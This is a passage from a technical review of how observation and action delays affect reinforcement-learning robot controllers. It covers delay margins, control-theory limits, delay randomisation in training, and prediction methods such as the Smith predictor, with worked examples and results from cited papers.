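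$$K = \frac{2}{1+\sqrt{1+4r}}$$

With $r = 10$, this gives $K = 0.27$ and a delay margin of 5.3 steps. With $r = 0.1$, it gives $K = 0.92$ and a margin of 1.15 steps, and as $r$ approaches zero the margin falls to one step. Reinforcement learning developers often include a similar penalty on motor effort in the reward, perhaps to save energy or protect the motors. This penalty also affects how much delay the finished policy can take, even if the developers never consider delay.

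Caution can buy any delay margin in the drifting system, because an error there doesn't grow by itself. An unstable system sets a limit. Suppose an error grows as $e^{pt}$ if nobody corrects it:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = px + u$$

A policy $u = -kx$ has to correct faster than the error grows, so $k$ must exceed $p$. Its crossover frequency is $\sqrt{k^2-p^2}$ and its delay margin is

$$\frac{\arctan(\omega_c/p)}{\omega_c}$$

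The margin rises as $k$ falls towards $p$, but it stays below $1/p$. If the error grows by a factor of $e$ every second, no policy of this form can remain stable with a delay of one second, however small $k$ is.

### What control theory guarantees

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the best policy for a linear system with a quadratic cost and exact measurements of the whole state. In continuous time, it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees for any system and any weights in the cost. *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) showed that the regulator is also robust in systems with several control inputs.

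This theorem guarantees an angle, which is not the same as a number of milliseconds. In the unstable system above, with a cost of $qx^2 + u^2$, the regulator has $k = p + \sqrt{p^2+q}$, which is at least $2p$. For $p = 1$ per second, the margins are:

| $k$ | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0° | 605 ms |
| 10 | 84.3° | 148 ms |
| 100 | 89.4° | 16 ms |

Putting more weight on the error increases the phase margin but greatly reduces the delay margin. A fast regulator can therefore meet the guarantee and still become unstable under a short delay. The guarantee also doesn't apply to regulators that act in discrete steps, as most learned policies do, although their margins approach the continuous-time ones as the steps get shorter.

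Even in continuous time, the guarantee no longer holds if the regulator has to estimate part of the state from noisy measurements. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) cites the known result that such a regulator can be optimal and yet arbitrarily close to instability. The original 1978 counterexample has two state variables and one noisy measurement. With the cost weight and the noise level both set to 1, the regulator becomes unstable if its corrections are 5.6% stronger than intended, and other settings can make this tolerance arbitrarily small.

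The counterexample concerns the strength of the corrections, but estimation also reduces the tolerance for delay. With the same settings, the phase margin is 61.8 degrees when the regulator measures both variables and 9.0 degrees when it has to estimate them. The delay margin falls from 0.27 to 0.13 time units. This matters in practice because many robots estimate their velocities instead of measuring them.

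Middleton and Miller proved a limit that applies to a much wider class of controllers. A linear time-invariant (LTI) controller computes its output as a fixed linear function of present and past measurements. It may have memory, but its rule doesn't change over time. For a linear system with one input and one measurement, they proved that the achievable delay margin is finite if and only if the system has a nonzero unstable pole. This means that, left alone, some error grows exponentially or oscillates indefinitely. If an error grows as $e^{pt}$, no LTI controller can have a delay margin above

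$$\frac{2}{p}$$

A controller can get arbitrarily close to this limit if the system has no other unstable pole and doesn't first move the wrong way in response to a correction. Controllers that get very close are impractical, because a small error in the strength of their corrections makes the loop unstable. If the system first moves the wrong way, the limit can be much lower, approaching zero in the worst cases.

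Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, put the limits for different kinds of instability into one formula. For a pair of unstable poles at distance $r$ from the origin and at angles $\pm\theta$ to the positive real axis, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\pi\sin\theta + 2\max\{\cos\theta,\ \theta\sin\theta\}\right)$$

The upper bound on the delay is $2/r$ at $\theta = 0$, where errors grow without oscillating. At $\theta = 90^\circ$, where errors oscillate without growing, the bound is $2\pi/r$, one full period of the oscillation. Ringh and colleagues describe finding the exact maximum for systems in general as an unsolved problem.

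For a body balanced one metre above its pivot, with one motor and one angle sensor, $p$ is about 3.1 per second and the delay limit is about 0.64 seconds. The simulated robot Cassie fell at a delay of 10 milliseconds, far below that limit.

The $2/p$ limit applies to a single controller that has to work at every delay from zero up to the margin. *A closed-loop LTI SISO system with an unstable open-loop plant* points out that a controller can stabilise an unstable system at a delay above the limit if it doesn't also have to work at all the shorter ones. The limit is therefore relevant to delay mismatch, where a policy has to work both in an undelayed simulator and on a delayed robot, and perhaps at every delay in between, but it doesn't apply to a policy designed for one known delay.

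Controllers whose rule changes over time can also avoid the limit. *Use of time-varying control to achieve an arbitrarily large delay margin* (Miller and Davison, 2002) shows that a linear controller of this kind can be designed to have any delay margin, however large. The result covers only stability, so it doesn't imply good performance at long delays.

### Why the guarantees don't cover a neural network

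A neural network policy usually violates several conditions of the 60-degree theorem. Tsitsiklis and Athans's *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable Nonlinear Stochastic Optimal Regulators* extends the theorem to nonlinear systems, so nonlinearity alone doesn't rule it out. The extended theorem still requires that the policy be optimal and measure every state variable, that the control enter the dynamics linearly, and that the cost penalise the control quadratically. The cart-and-pole task, for example, has no penalty on pushes. Even with a suitable reward, training finds a policy that scores well but may not be exactly optimal.

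Phase margin is hard to define for a neural network. A linear policy reacts twice as strongly to an error of 2 as to an error of 1, so its crossover frequency doesn't depend on the size of the error. A network may react strongly to small errors and weakly to large ones, or differently in different postures. Wafi (2026) warns in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* that inserting a network into the formula for a linear stability margin doesn't give a valid result. The calculation needs a linear approximation of the policy, which is accurate only near the point where it was made.

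*Aggressive Online Control of a Quadrotor via Deep Network Representations* (2019) shows that such a local margin can be misleading. The paper calculates a margin of 63.8 milliseconds for a drone controlled by a neural network, and describes this margin as mostly informative about hovering. In simulated flight with a delay of 36 milliseconds, just over half the margin, the drone could no longer follow its path or hover at the end of it. The manoeuvre probably took the drone too far from hovering for the linear approximation to apply.

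Some policies have no useful linear approximation even locally. Suppose a policy moves a number at 1 unit per second, always in the direction that would bring it towards zero according to an observation $\tau$ seconds old. The number passes zero, continues for another $\tau$ seconds until the observation changes sign, and then turns back, so it keeps swinging between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ with a period of $4\tau$. Any delay prevents the number from settling at zero, so the delay margin is strictly zero, but a swing of one hundredth of a unit may be harmless. A policy that balances a pole on a cart and can only push the cart left or right has a similar problem when the pole is nearly upright.

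The $2/p$ limit carries over to neural network policies better than the 60-degree guarantee does. A smooth network without memory behaves almost like a linear policy when the robot is very close to its balance point. If that linear approximation is unstable, small errors grow under the network too. So no single network of this kind can make the robot settle at its balance point for every delay from zero to some value above $2/p$, at least in the systems Middleton and Miller considered. It might still keep the robot upright but wobbling. A network with memory could exceed the limit if its training had taught it to adjust to the delay.

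### Measuring a margin by experiment

A developer can avoid the difficulties of calculation by adding delay until the loop fails. Turchetta and colleagues define the delay margin of a learned policy in a way that requires no model of the system. It is the largest $d$ for which the system remains stable under

$$u_t = \pi(o_{t-d})$$

where $o_{t-d}$ is the observation from $d$ steps ago. To test one delay, they reset the system close to the point where it should settle, run the policy on delayed observations, and check whether the resulting motion is stable. The same test works in a simulator and on a real machine.

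Each test takes time and may damage the hardware, so the choice of delays matters. If a policy is stable without delay and fails at 16 steps, a developer can test 8 steps next, then 4 or 12 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Four tests narrow the margin to within one step. This search assumes that a policy that fails at one delay also fails at all longer ones. In the alternating-light task, however, copying fails at three steps and succeeds at four, so a developer should also check some of the delays that the search skipped. The useful figure for deployment is the delay below which every delay is safe, which is Miller and Davison's definition of the margin.

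Stability describes long-run behavior, but experiments are finite, as Turchetta and colleagues point out, so the length of each test matters too. In the drifting system, a policy with $K = 0.3$ is unstable at a delay of five steps, but its swings grow by only about 0.7% per step. They take about 100 steps to double, so a 20-step test could easily miss the instability. Comparing the size of the swings early and late in a run detects the problem sooner than waiting for a fall.

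Starting near the balance point also gives only a local margin, like the one calculated for the drone. A policy that recovers from a small push at a given delay may not recover from a large one. Turchetta and colleagues note that their method works with any definition of success and failure, so a developer could run whole episodes from realistic starting states and count how many succeed at each delay. The result would depend on the chosen episodes and on the success rate the developer considers acceptable, but it would be closer to what happens in deployment.

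Turchetta and colleagues also used the measured margin during training. Their algorithm measures each policy's performance and margin, and uses both to choose the next policy to try. It looks for policies that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, and the developer picks a compromise from among them. They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a pole attached to a rotating arm, and report that it outperformed ordinary optimisation both in transferring policies from simulation and in training directly on the hardware. The robustness measures in these experiments included tolerance for stronger or weaker corrections as well as for delay, so the improvement isn't evidence about delay alone.

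### Published margins of learned controllers

Few papers report a delay margin for a learned policy, and Alves Neto lists certifying stability among the open problems of reinforcement learning with delays. Most available figures come from tests at a handful of delays, which give the margin only roughly. In the Cassie test, for example, it fell between 5 and 10 milliseconds for the policy and motor controller together.

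*Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (2021) tested an LQR policy on a simulated cart and pole. LQR policies are stable by design when there is no delay, but this one became unstable at a delay of 0.05 time units. If it met the conditions of the 60-degree theorem, its crossover frequency must have been at least $1.047/0.05$, or about 21 radians per time unit. A neural network policy trained for that delay kept the pole balanced, so the task was still possible, and the LQR policy failed because it reacted too fast for the delay.

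Wafi tested a neural network policy on a simulated slow industrial process with a sticking valve. The process takes about 156 seconds to complete 63% of its response to a change in the valve. The policy, trained without delay, worked at delays below about 20 seconds but tracked worse at longer ones. Tracking can worsen well before a loop becomes unstable, so the 20-second figure isn't strictly a delay margin.

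The process in Wafi's test is stable without control, so it would remain stable at any delay if the policy left the valve alone. Wafi also gives a condition under which a policy that reacts to the delayed state is stable at every constant delay. Roughly, the system has to be stable without control and the policy has to react weakly enough. But a policy that hardly reacts does little to bring the process to its target, so a developer who wants fast tracking has to accept that the loop will become unstable beyond some delay.

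## Training on a range of delays

A developer who trains a policy in simulation may not know how late the robot's observations will be, and the delay can change with the computer or its workload. The developer can therefore draw the delay at random during training, a method called delay randomisation, so that the policy encounters many delays.

### How delay randomisation works

A typical version has four steps:

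1. The developer chooses a distribution, such as every whole number of steps from 0 to 4 with equal probability.
2. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a delay $d$.
3. The simulator stores every new observation in a queue and passes the policy the one from $d$ steps ago.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the rewards as usual, and the next episode starts with a new draw.

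Training then searches for the policy with the highest average return over the drawn delays:

$$\max_\pi \sum_d p(d)\,J_d(\pi)$$

Here $p(d)$ is the probability of drawing delay $d$. Alves Neto gives a more general form that also covers lost packets. Because training maximises an average, a delay with a small probability has little influence on the policy, which may then perform badly at that delay.

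Real delays don't come in whole steps. *QuadKAN* (2025), which trains a four-legged robot, draws a continuous delay for each episode and mixes the two nearest stored observations. If the delay is $k$ whole simulator steps plus a fraction $\alpha$ of a step, the policy receives

$$\tilde s_t = (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-k} + \alpha\,s_{t-k-1}$$

With steps of 5 milliseconds and a delay of 12 milliseconds, the delayed observation is a mixture of 60% of the observation from two steps ago and 40% of the one from three steps ago. Camera images get their own random delays. The policy receives four images at a time, and the simulator picks one at random from each of four consecutive blocks of recent images.

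A simulator can also draw a new delay at every step, which imitates a busy network. If the draws are independent, the policy can receive an older state than the one it saw at the previous step. For example, a delay of one at step 10 shows it state 9, and a delay of four at step 11 then shows it state 7. The simulator of Fu and colleagues prevents this by never letting the delay grow by more than one per step. Sandha and colleagues combined both kinds of draw by fixing a latency for each episode and then varying it by up to one simulator step at every decision.

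### One policy for several delays

A policy that receives only the late observation has to respond to it in the same way at every delay. In the earlier example of the alternating light, suppose the delay is zero in half of the episodes and one step in the other half. Naming the observed state is right only when the delay is zero, and naming the opposite state is right only when the delay is one step. Every policy that receives only the observation is therefore right 50% of the time, while one that also receives the delay can always be right.

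The compromise is less drastic in the drifting-number example. Suppose the delay is 0, 1 or 2 steps with equal probability and stays fixed throughout a long episode. The table shows the average cost per step.

| Policy | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without delay, corrects 61.8% of the observed error | 1.62 | 3.62 | no limit | no limit |
| Best single fraction for all three delays, about 33% | 2.01 | 2.86 | 4.38 | 3.08 |
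| Receives the delay and uses the best fraction for each | 1.62 | 2.82 | 4.18 | 2.87 |
| Receives the delay and its own past corrections | 1.62 | 2.62 | 3.62 | 2.62 |

Randomising the delay during training removes the instability at a delay of two steps. But when there is no delay, the resulting compromise policy corrects errors too gently, so its cost is 24% higher than necessary.

A policy with memory may be able to infer the delay. In the drifting system, a correction shows up in the next observation if there is no delay and three observations later if the delay is two steps. The policy can compare its past corrections with the changes it observes, but this takes many steps because noise hides the effect of any single correction. This works best if the delay stays the same for a whole episode. Memory doesn't help with the light, because the agent's answers don't affect the light and the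 observations alternate in the same way at either delay.

### What Peng and colleagues randomised

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) contains an often-cited result in favour of randomising delay, although the experiment didn't vary the age of the observations. Sandha and colleagues correctly report that success on a real robot fell from 89% to 29%, but they attribute the drop to leaving randomised delay out of training.

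Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 quantities, including masses, friction and the time between actions. This time was 40 milliseconds plus a random extra, which the simulator drew at every step from an exponential distribution. The distribution's mean was between 1 and 8 milliseconds and stayed fixed within an episode. This variation in timing is closer to irregular sampling than to observation delay, because the policy always received the current state, apart from some added sensor noise. Peng and colleagues describe the variation as a simple model of the controller's latency.

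The policy trained with everything randomised succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm. When training used a fixed time between actions, the policy succeeded in 29% of 17 trials. The gap is too large to be explained by the number of trials, but training runs also vary by chance, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many runs each figure covers. Other randomisations mattered too, as success fell to 25% when training left out sensor noise and to 48% when it kept the puck's friction fixed. The experiment is good evidence for varying the timing in training, but only indirect evidence about old observations.

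Memory also seemed to help. A recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 67% of 12 trials for a memoryless policy and 70% of 20 trials for a memoryless policy that also received its last eight states and actions. These differences are uncertain because there were so few trials, and they reflect all 95 quantities together.

### Giving the policy the measured delay

A robot can measure its own timing, so Sandha and colleagues tested whether a policy needs to infer the delay. They trained pairs of policies on the same random delays. One policy in each pair received only the usual observations, while the other also received the current latency and the interval between observations.

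They trained both kinds of policy in a simulator with latencies of 10 to 120 milliseconds, then tested them on the DeepRacer model car. The table shows how many of 24 attempted laps the car completed on a real track, with three trained policies of each kind, and the average speed the policies chose in simulation.

| | 20 ms | 60 ms | 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps, random delays only | 20 | 11 | 7 |
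| Laps, random delays and measured timing | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Speed, random delays only | 1.45 m/s | 1.44 m/s | 1.45 m/s |
| Speed, random delays and measured timing | 1.50 m/s | 1.45 m/s | 1.40 m/s |

All three latencies were within the training range, yet the policies without the measurements completed only 7 of 24 laps at the longest one. Training on a delay therefore doesn't guarantee good performance at that delay. The policies with the measurements slowed down as the latency grew, mainly in the curves, while the others drove at the same speed at every latency. Neither of the six-lap differences, at 60 and 100 milliseconds, would be conclusive by itself, but both agree with the simulations, where the measurements also helped.

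Another test on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, compared the benefit of memory with the benefit of the measurements. The table lists the highest average reward during training.

| | Memoryless | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays only | 857 | 974 |
| Random delays and measured timing | 1,199 | 1,278 |

The measurements added more than 300 points with or without memory, while memory added about 80 to 120. The benefit of memory is also less certain than that of the measurements, because the recurrent policies trained for about 10,000 iterations, compared with 2,400 for the others, and Sandha and colleagues used different training software for the two kinds of network. In theory, memory should still help when the delay is known, because it can keep track of the policy's recent actions.

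Some newer robots use a measured delay as well. In *GAE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot copies the movements of a human operator. During training, the simulator delayed the operator's movements by different amounts, gave the policy the length of the delay, and rewarded it for matching the operator's current movements. At deployment, the developers can set this input to the measured latency. On the hardest movements, the success rate fell only from 93.9% without delay to 92.1% with a delay of five steps, while the average error in the position of the robot's body parts rose by 24%. The success rate understates the decline because success only required each tracked point to stay within 50 centimetres of its target. The problem was also easier than most in one respect, because the robot's information about its own body was not delayed.

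### Outside the training range and at its edges

Fu and colleagues tested teams trained with random delays. For the pursuit game Tag, the training delays ranged from three to nine steps, and the networks were recurrent but had no other way to account for the delay. The table compares these teams' average reward with that of the team trained without delay.

| Tag | 0 steps | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
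| Trained without delay | 213.4 | 136.2 | 84.5 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Trained with delays of 3–9 steps | 110.2 | 135.2 | 125.4 | 112.6 | 101.5 |

The second team did worse with current observations than with observations three steps old, so reducing the delay can also hurt performance. A pursuer that has learned to aim ahead of the target's observed position probably overshoots when that position is current. Randomising the delay in training clearly helped at delays of six steps or more, even at 12 steps, which is outside the training range. It made no difference at three steps, and it reduced the reward by almost half when there was no delay.

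In the StarCraft battles, training covered delays of zero to six steps. The next table gives the percentage of battles won. The teams with "training aids" had a critic that received undelayed information, and they began training with current observations and gradually switched to delayed ones. In the tests, they received the same kind of information as the plain teams.

| Battle and training | 0 steps | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
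|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkers, plain | 82.9 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 69.9 | 65.0 |
| Marines, plain | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Marines, with training aids | 58.1 | 80.2 | 57.2 | 20.5 | 3.0 |
| Hydralisks, plain | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hydralisks, with training aids | 50.8 | 70.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

With the training aids, the Marine and Hydralisk teams won about 20 percentage points fewer battles with no delay than with a two-step delay, even though the training range included zero and training began with current observations. This is probably because the simulator varied the delay of each unit's information separately, so all of it was rarely current at once. The final policy may have lost what it had learned early in training about acting on fully current information.

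In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six simulated robot tasks, with the delay for each observation drawn evenly from 0 to 20 steps. They then tested the agents on three other distributions of delays within that range: 0 to 10 steps, 10 to 20 steps, and a narrow distribution around 10.

Two of the agents used a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the environment changes. One received newly arrived observations as a stack of inputs, with no special handling of their timing. The other, a delay-aware agent, used timestamps to assign each observation to the right moment and filled the gaps with predictions. The stacked agent hardly improved when delays were shorter and got much worse when they were longer. The delay-aware agent did much better with shorter delays and remained stable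 with longer ones. But under the training distribution, the stacked agent scored higher on the one-legged robot Hopper, with 2,982 compared with 1,714 for the delay-aware agent.

The test with delays of 10 to 20 steps was less familiar to the agent than it looks, because newer observations often overtake older ones when each has its own delay. With delays of 0 to 20 steps, the newest observation available is only about 4.4 steps old on average, and it is at least ten steps old only 4% of the time. With delays of 10 to 20 steps, it is always at least ten steps old and averages about 12.9. Developers comparing training and deployment should therefore check the age of the newest available observation as well as the individual delays.

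If the real delay is shorter than the delays in training, the robot can hold back each observation until it is as old as the training range requires. This gives up fresh information, but it would have raised the Tag team's reward from 110.2 to 135.2. Karamzade and colleagues use the same idea as a minimum standard, since an agent that can't benefit from shorter delays could just as well wait. Holding back observations doesn't help when the real delay is longer than the training range.

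### How current robots set their ranges

Recent work on legged robots often delays motor commands by at most about 20 milliseconds. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) draws a delay of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds for each episode. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) also uses delays of up to 20 milliseconds, which is the time between its policy's decisions. *KiRAS* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot, uses delays of up to 15 milliseconds, also no longer than the time between its policy's decisions. *CrossBFM* (2026) uses delays of zero to four simulator steps.

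Other developers delay some signals more than others. In *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026), the joint readings are up to two steps late, while those of the body's tilt and rotation are current. The policy receives the last 20 steps of observations and actions, which could help it infer the delay. Information about the surroundings usually takes longer to process, so *No More Blind Spots* (2025) delays the terrain map by up to 100 milliseconds and the motor torques by up to 3 milliseconds.

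A range is only useful if it covers the delay of the real machine. *Booster Gym* measured a delay of 9 to 12 milliseconds and trained with 0 to 20. *Reflex* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid to catch thrown boxes with observations of the box that were 20 to 60 milliseconds old, and gave the policy the age of each observation. The median latency in one version of the real system was 69 milliseconds, longer than any delay in this stage of training. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range of 5 to 10 timesteps by the end of training. The Tag result suggests that a policy trained this way could do worse on a robot with a delay below that range.

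Few of these papers measure how much the randomised delay helps. Jia and colleagues found that a controller trained without it had a catch rate 5 to 11 percentage points lower at every delay they tested, but they trained only one controller of each kind. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) calls delay and joint friction the two indispensable randomisations for its two-legged robot. According to *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025), simulated delay was essential to stop a humanoid from jittering. *Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) reports that a controller transferred successfully to a real four-legged robot after its developers added latency to the training. These results all support including some delay, but they don't show which range works best or whether a constant delay would work as well.

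### The price of a wide range

Random delays make learning harder because the same action in the same observed state leads to different results. Sandha and colleagues point out that the critic's estimates of future reward become noisier if it doesn't receive the length of the delay as an input. Peng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving the critic the true values of the randomised quantities.

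*Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* reports that training with random delays in every simulated environment was difficult. It used a constant delay of one step in half of the environments and none in the rest, which sped up training and still prevented the jitter. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* makes the early stages of training easier by starting with a minimum delay of two timesteps and gradually raising it to five. The plain Marine and Hydralisk teams, an extreme case of failed learning, won at most 1% of their battles even without delay. The training aids raised this to more than 50% without giving the finished policies any additional information.

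Learning can still be fast. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), simulated humanoids learned to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes, with random pushes, delayed actions and several other randomisations. Alves Neto rates the method as inefficient with training data but easy to implement, and recommends combining it with memory when delays vary.

A wide range can also make a policy too cautious. In the drifting system, a policy that corrects a fixed fraction of the observed error must keep that fraction below 28.5% to be stable at every delay up to five steps. Its average cost without delay is then at least 2.21 instead of 1.62. A policy that can measure or infer the delay can avoid this increase by making gentle corrections only when the delay is long. Similarly, the DeepRacer policies with measured timing slowed down only at the longer latencies.

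Measurements on robots mostly concern randomisation in general. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compared three sets of ranges for a humanoid. The typical error in forward speed was 0.27 metres per second with wide ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.35 with narrow ones. The paper attributes the drawback of very wide ranges to conservative behaviour. The comparison changed the ranges of several quantities together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of delay.

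The tutorial *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends that developers of precise or fast robots first measure the machine's important properties and then randomise only what remains uncertain. It also advises testing the policy under normal conditions and at delays not used in training. For a robot with a measured delay of 9 to 12 milliseconds, a developer might train with delays of 5 to 15 milliseconds and test at 0, 10 and 20. The test at 0 is as important as the test at 20, because a policy trained only with delays may depend on them.

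## Estimating the present from old observations

With delay randomisation, a policy learns to tolerate old observations. An agent can often do better by using its recent actions to estimate the present state, as the delay-aware policy did in the drifting system. The estimation method depends on what the agent or its developer knows about the delay.

### A known, fixed delay

The simplest approach is to train an ordinary algorithm on the augmented state, which adds the agent's recent actions to the last observed state. This loses nothing in principle, because the best policy for the new problem is also the best for the delayed one (*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback*, 2026). But with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and a delay of $d$ steps, there are $|S||A|^d$ augmented states. Zhan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Time-delay System*, cites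 a result that the experience one standard training method needs grows in proportion to this number.

BPQL, the delay-aware algorithm that Wikman and colleagues used in their noise tests, avoids part of this growth. Its policy receives the augmented state, but its critic learns from the true states, as Wang and colleagues' critic does. Zhan compares BPQL with SAC trained on the augmented state, using scores in which 1 is roughly what an agent achieves without delay.

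| Agent | HalfCheetah, 5 steps | 25 | 50 | Humanoid, 5 steps | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with augmented state | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| BPQL | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Both agents receive the same information, so SAC's failure on HalfCheetah comes from how it learned. BPQL's collapse on Humanoid at a delay of 25 steps may also be partly a training problem, because Wikman and colleagues' version still achieved more than two thirds as much return at a delay of 24 steps as it did at three. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) reports that training critics on information that arrives later, while giving the policy only the delayed observation, can also improve learning.

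Another approach leaves the undelayed policy as it is and predicts the state it should act on:

1. Start from the last observed state, $s_{t-d}$.
2. Give this state and the action $a_{t-d}$ to a model of the environment, which predicts the next state.
3. Repeat with each later action up to $a_{t-1}$. The result is an estimate $\hat s_t$ of the current state.
4. Apply the undelayed policy to $\hat s_t$.

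Estimating the current state from old observations directly repairs a policy trained without delay. The simulator used to train the policy can serve as the model for making these estimates if it runs fast enough. Some developers instead learn the model from data. Liotet and colleagues describe versions of this method that predict only the most probable current state and versions that simulate many possible current states.

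Prediction errors accumulate over the steps. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and the system multiplies existing errors by $a$ per step. After ten steps, the total can reach 0.045 for $a = 0.8$, 0.10 for $a = 1$ and 0.26 for $a = 1.2$. Lee and colleagues tested an agent that uses a learned model to predict the present one step at a time. It performed respectably on tasks with few state variables but inconsistently overall, and they attribute the inconsistency to accumulating errors. Delay still lowers performance even when the model is perfect.

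### The Smith predictor, and a wrong delay

Control engineers have used a similar method since 1957. The Smith predictor runs two simulated copies of the controlled process, one without delay and one with the assumed delay. If their outputs are $y_0$ and $y_n$, and $y$ is the real measurement, the controller receives

$$y_f = y - y_n + y_0$$

If the simulation is accurate and nothing disturbs the process, $y$ and $y_n$ cancel. The controller then reacts to the undelayed simulation $y_0$, as it would in the delay-free conditions it was designed for. A disturbance changes $y - y_n$, but only after the delay.

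Wafi combines the predictor with a neural network policy trained without delay. The analysis covers linear controllers. For a controller $K$ and a process $G$ whose delay the factor $T$ represents, an exact match between process and simulation gives the response to a new target as

$$\frac{KG}{1+KG}\,T$$

The denominator determines whether the loop is stable, and it no longer contains the delay. The factor $T$ remains, so the process still responds late.

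The match is exact only if the assumed delay is right. In the drifting system, $y_0 - y_n$ is the sum of the most recent corrections. With an assumed delay of $m$ steps and an actual delay of $d$, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat x(t) = x(t-d) + u(t-m) + \cdots + u(t-1)$$

The table gives the average cost per step when the policy $u = -0.618\,\hat x$ assumes a delay of two steps.

| Actual delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
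|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor that assumes two steps | 2.62 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 5.62 | no limit |
| Same policy without a predictor | 1.62 | 3.62 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Best policy for the actual delay | 1.62 | 2.62 | 3.62 | 4.62 | 5.62 |

The estimate counts some corrections twice if the actual delay is shorter than assumed, and leaves some out if it is longer. In this example, an error of one step in either direction adds 1 to the cost, and a delay two steps longer than assumed puts the system at the edge of instability. The predictor raises the delay at which the system reaches that edge from two steps to four, but when there is no delay, the policy does worse with the predictor than without it.

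Wafi also derives a general condition for a linear controller and a process that is stable by itself. The loop stays stable if

$$|\text{actual delay} - \text{assumed delay}| \times \max_\omega \left|\,\omega\,\Phi_0(i\omega)\right| < 1$$

where $\Phi_0 = KG/(1+KG)$ is the response without delay and $\omega$ is the frequency. If the undelayed loop covers 63% of the distance to a new target in $\tau_c$ seconds and approaches it exponentially, the maximum is $1/\tau_c$. The loop then tolerates any error in the assumed delay below $\tau_c$. A loop that takes ten seconds can be wrong by almost ten seconds, while one that takes 50 milliseconds needs an accurate measurement of the delay.

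For an unstable process, any small difference between the real process and its simulated copy grows, so the classical Smith predictor can fail even with the right delay. Starting each prediction from the latest observation prevents that drift. Wafi nevertheless tried the neural network policy with a Smith predictor on an unstable variant of the valve process. The policy tracked the target about equally well at every delay shown, and much better than without the predictor. But these were simulations of limited length, so they can't rule out a slowly growing error.

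### A known maximum delay

If the delay varies but never exceeds a known maximum, an agent can make it constant by waiting. Lee and colleagues call this the conservative agent. With a maximum of three steps, it uses the state from step 5 at step 8, whether that state arrived at step 6, 7 or 8. Any method for a constant delay then works without changes. The agent doesn't have to estimate each state's delay, but in practice it needs a timestamp or sequence number to put the states in order.

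In tests of this idea with BPQL on simulated robots, delays were drawn uniformly at random up to a maximum of 5, 10 or 20 steps. The scores were nearly identical to those with a constant delay equal to the maximum. This confirms that waiting works as intended, but it also shows that the agent gains nothing when observations arrive early.

Waiting out the longest delay can make an agent perform much worse. Suppose that each observation in the drifting system has its own delay, drawn uniformly from 0 to 20 steps. An agent that knew the age of each observation and always used the newest would have an average cost of about 6.0, while one that waited for 20 steps would have an average cost of 21.6.

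Waiting assumes that the delay has a reliable maximum rather than a fixed value, but many networks have no such maximum. A developer can choose a lower limit that holds most of the time. Wikman and colleagues found that this raised returns on some tasks, but on others the agents did worse or behaved unexpectedly when a message's delay exceeded the limit.

### A delay that is known only afterwards

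An agent that controls a robot over a network can't know how long its next command will take to arrive. Wikman and colleagues therefore let it send actions for several possible delays at once. A small program on the robot, which they call the interaction layer, measures the delay with its own clock and picks the actions meant for that delay.

Suppose the agent responds to an observation from step 17. Part of its message might look like this:

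| If the message arrives at | Action on arrival | Next action, if no newer message has come | The one after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 18 | for step 18 | for step 19 | for step 20 |
| Step 19 | for step 19 | for step 20 | for step 21 |
| Step 20 | for step 20 | for step 21 | for step 22 |

If the message arrives at step 20, the robot uses the third row. It works through that row until a newer message replaces it, so a lost message doesn't leave the robot without commands. The robot discards messages that arrive after a newer one and messages that took longer than the table covers. With each observation, it reports how late the last message was and which actions are waiting.

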